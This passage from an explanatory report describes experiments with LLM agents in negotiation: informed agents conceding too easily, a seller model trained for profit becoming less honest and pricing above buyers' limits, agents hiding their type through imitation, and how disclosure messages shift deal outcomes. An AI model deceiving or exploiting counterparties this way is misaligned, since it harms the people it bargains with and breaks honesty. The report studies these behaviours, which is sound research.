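The uninformed agents usually opened with demands beyond what their partner could accept, and the informed agents conceded too easily. For all five models, the informed side would have earned more if its partner had known the truth, although the gain was tiny for one model's sellers. But in these games the partner learned the truth from its instructions, and it might not have believed the same figure from a rival. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly reports that agents often identify what their partner values but do not reliably use this knowledge to their advantage.

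Training can make such agents more dangerous. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximize its profit as a seller, it became less honest, even though they had not directly rewarded deception. With one of the two training methods, its average price rose above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average.

Agents also correct false beliefs selectively. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes supply-chain bargaining between sellers and two types of buyer. High-type buyers had reason to hide their type, because a seller who recognised it could take more of their gains. They imitated low-type buyers at an average rate of 13.8 per cent, while low-type buyers tried to disguise themselves at a rate of 1.3 per cent. Low-type buyers, who benefited from being recognised, signalled their type about three times as often as high-type buyers.

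An agent may be more willing to correct a partner if it can do so without revealing its own limit. In a bargaining experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, some pairs learned only that a price acceptable to both existed, while others learned both limits exactly. The researchers scored each result from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split. GPT-6 Sol's average score was 0.71 with the simpler message and 0.83 with exact limits, while Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. For a pair like Grok's, the simpler message corrects the mistaken belief that no deal is possible without giving either side a precise figure to exploit. However, it has to come from someone who knows both limits, such as a marketplace operator.
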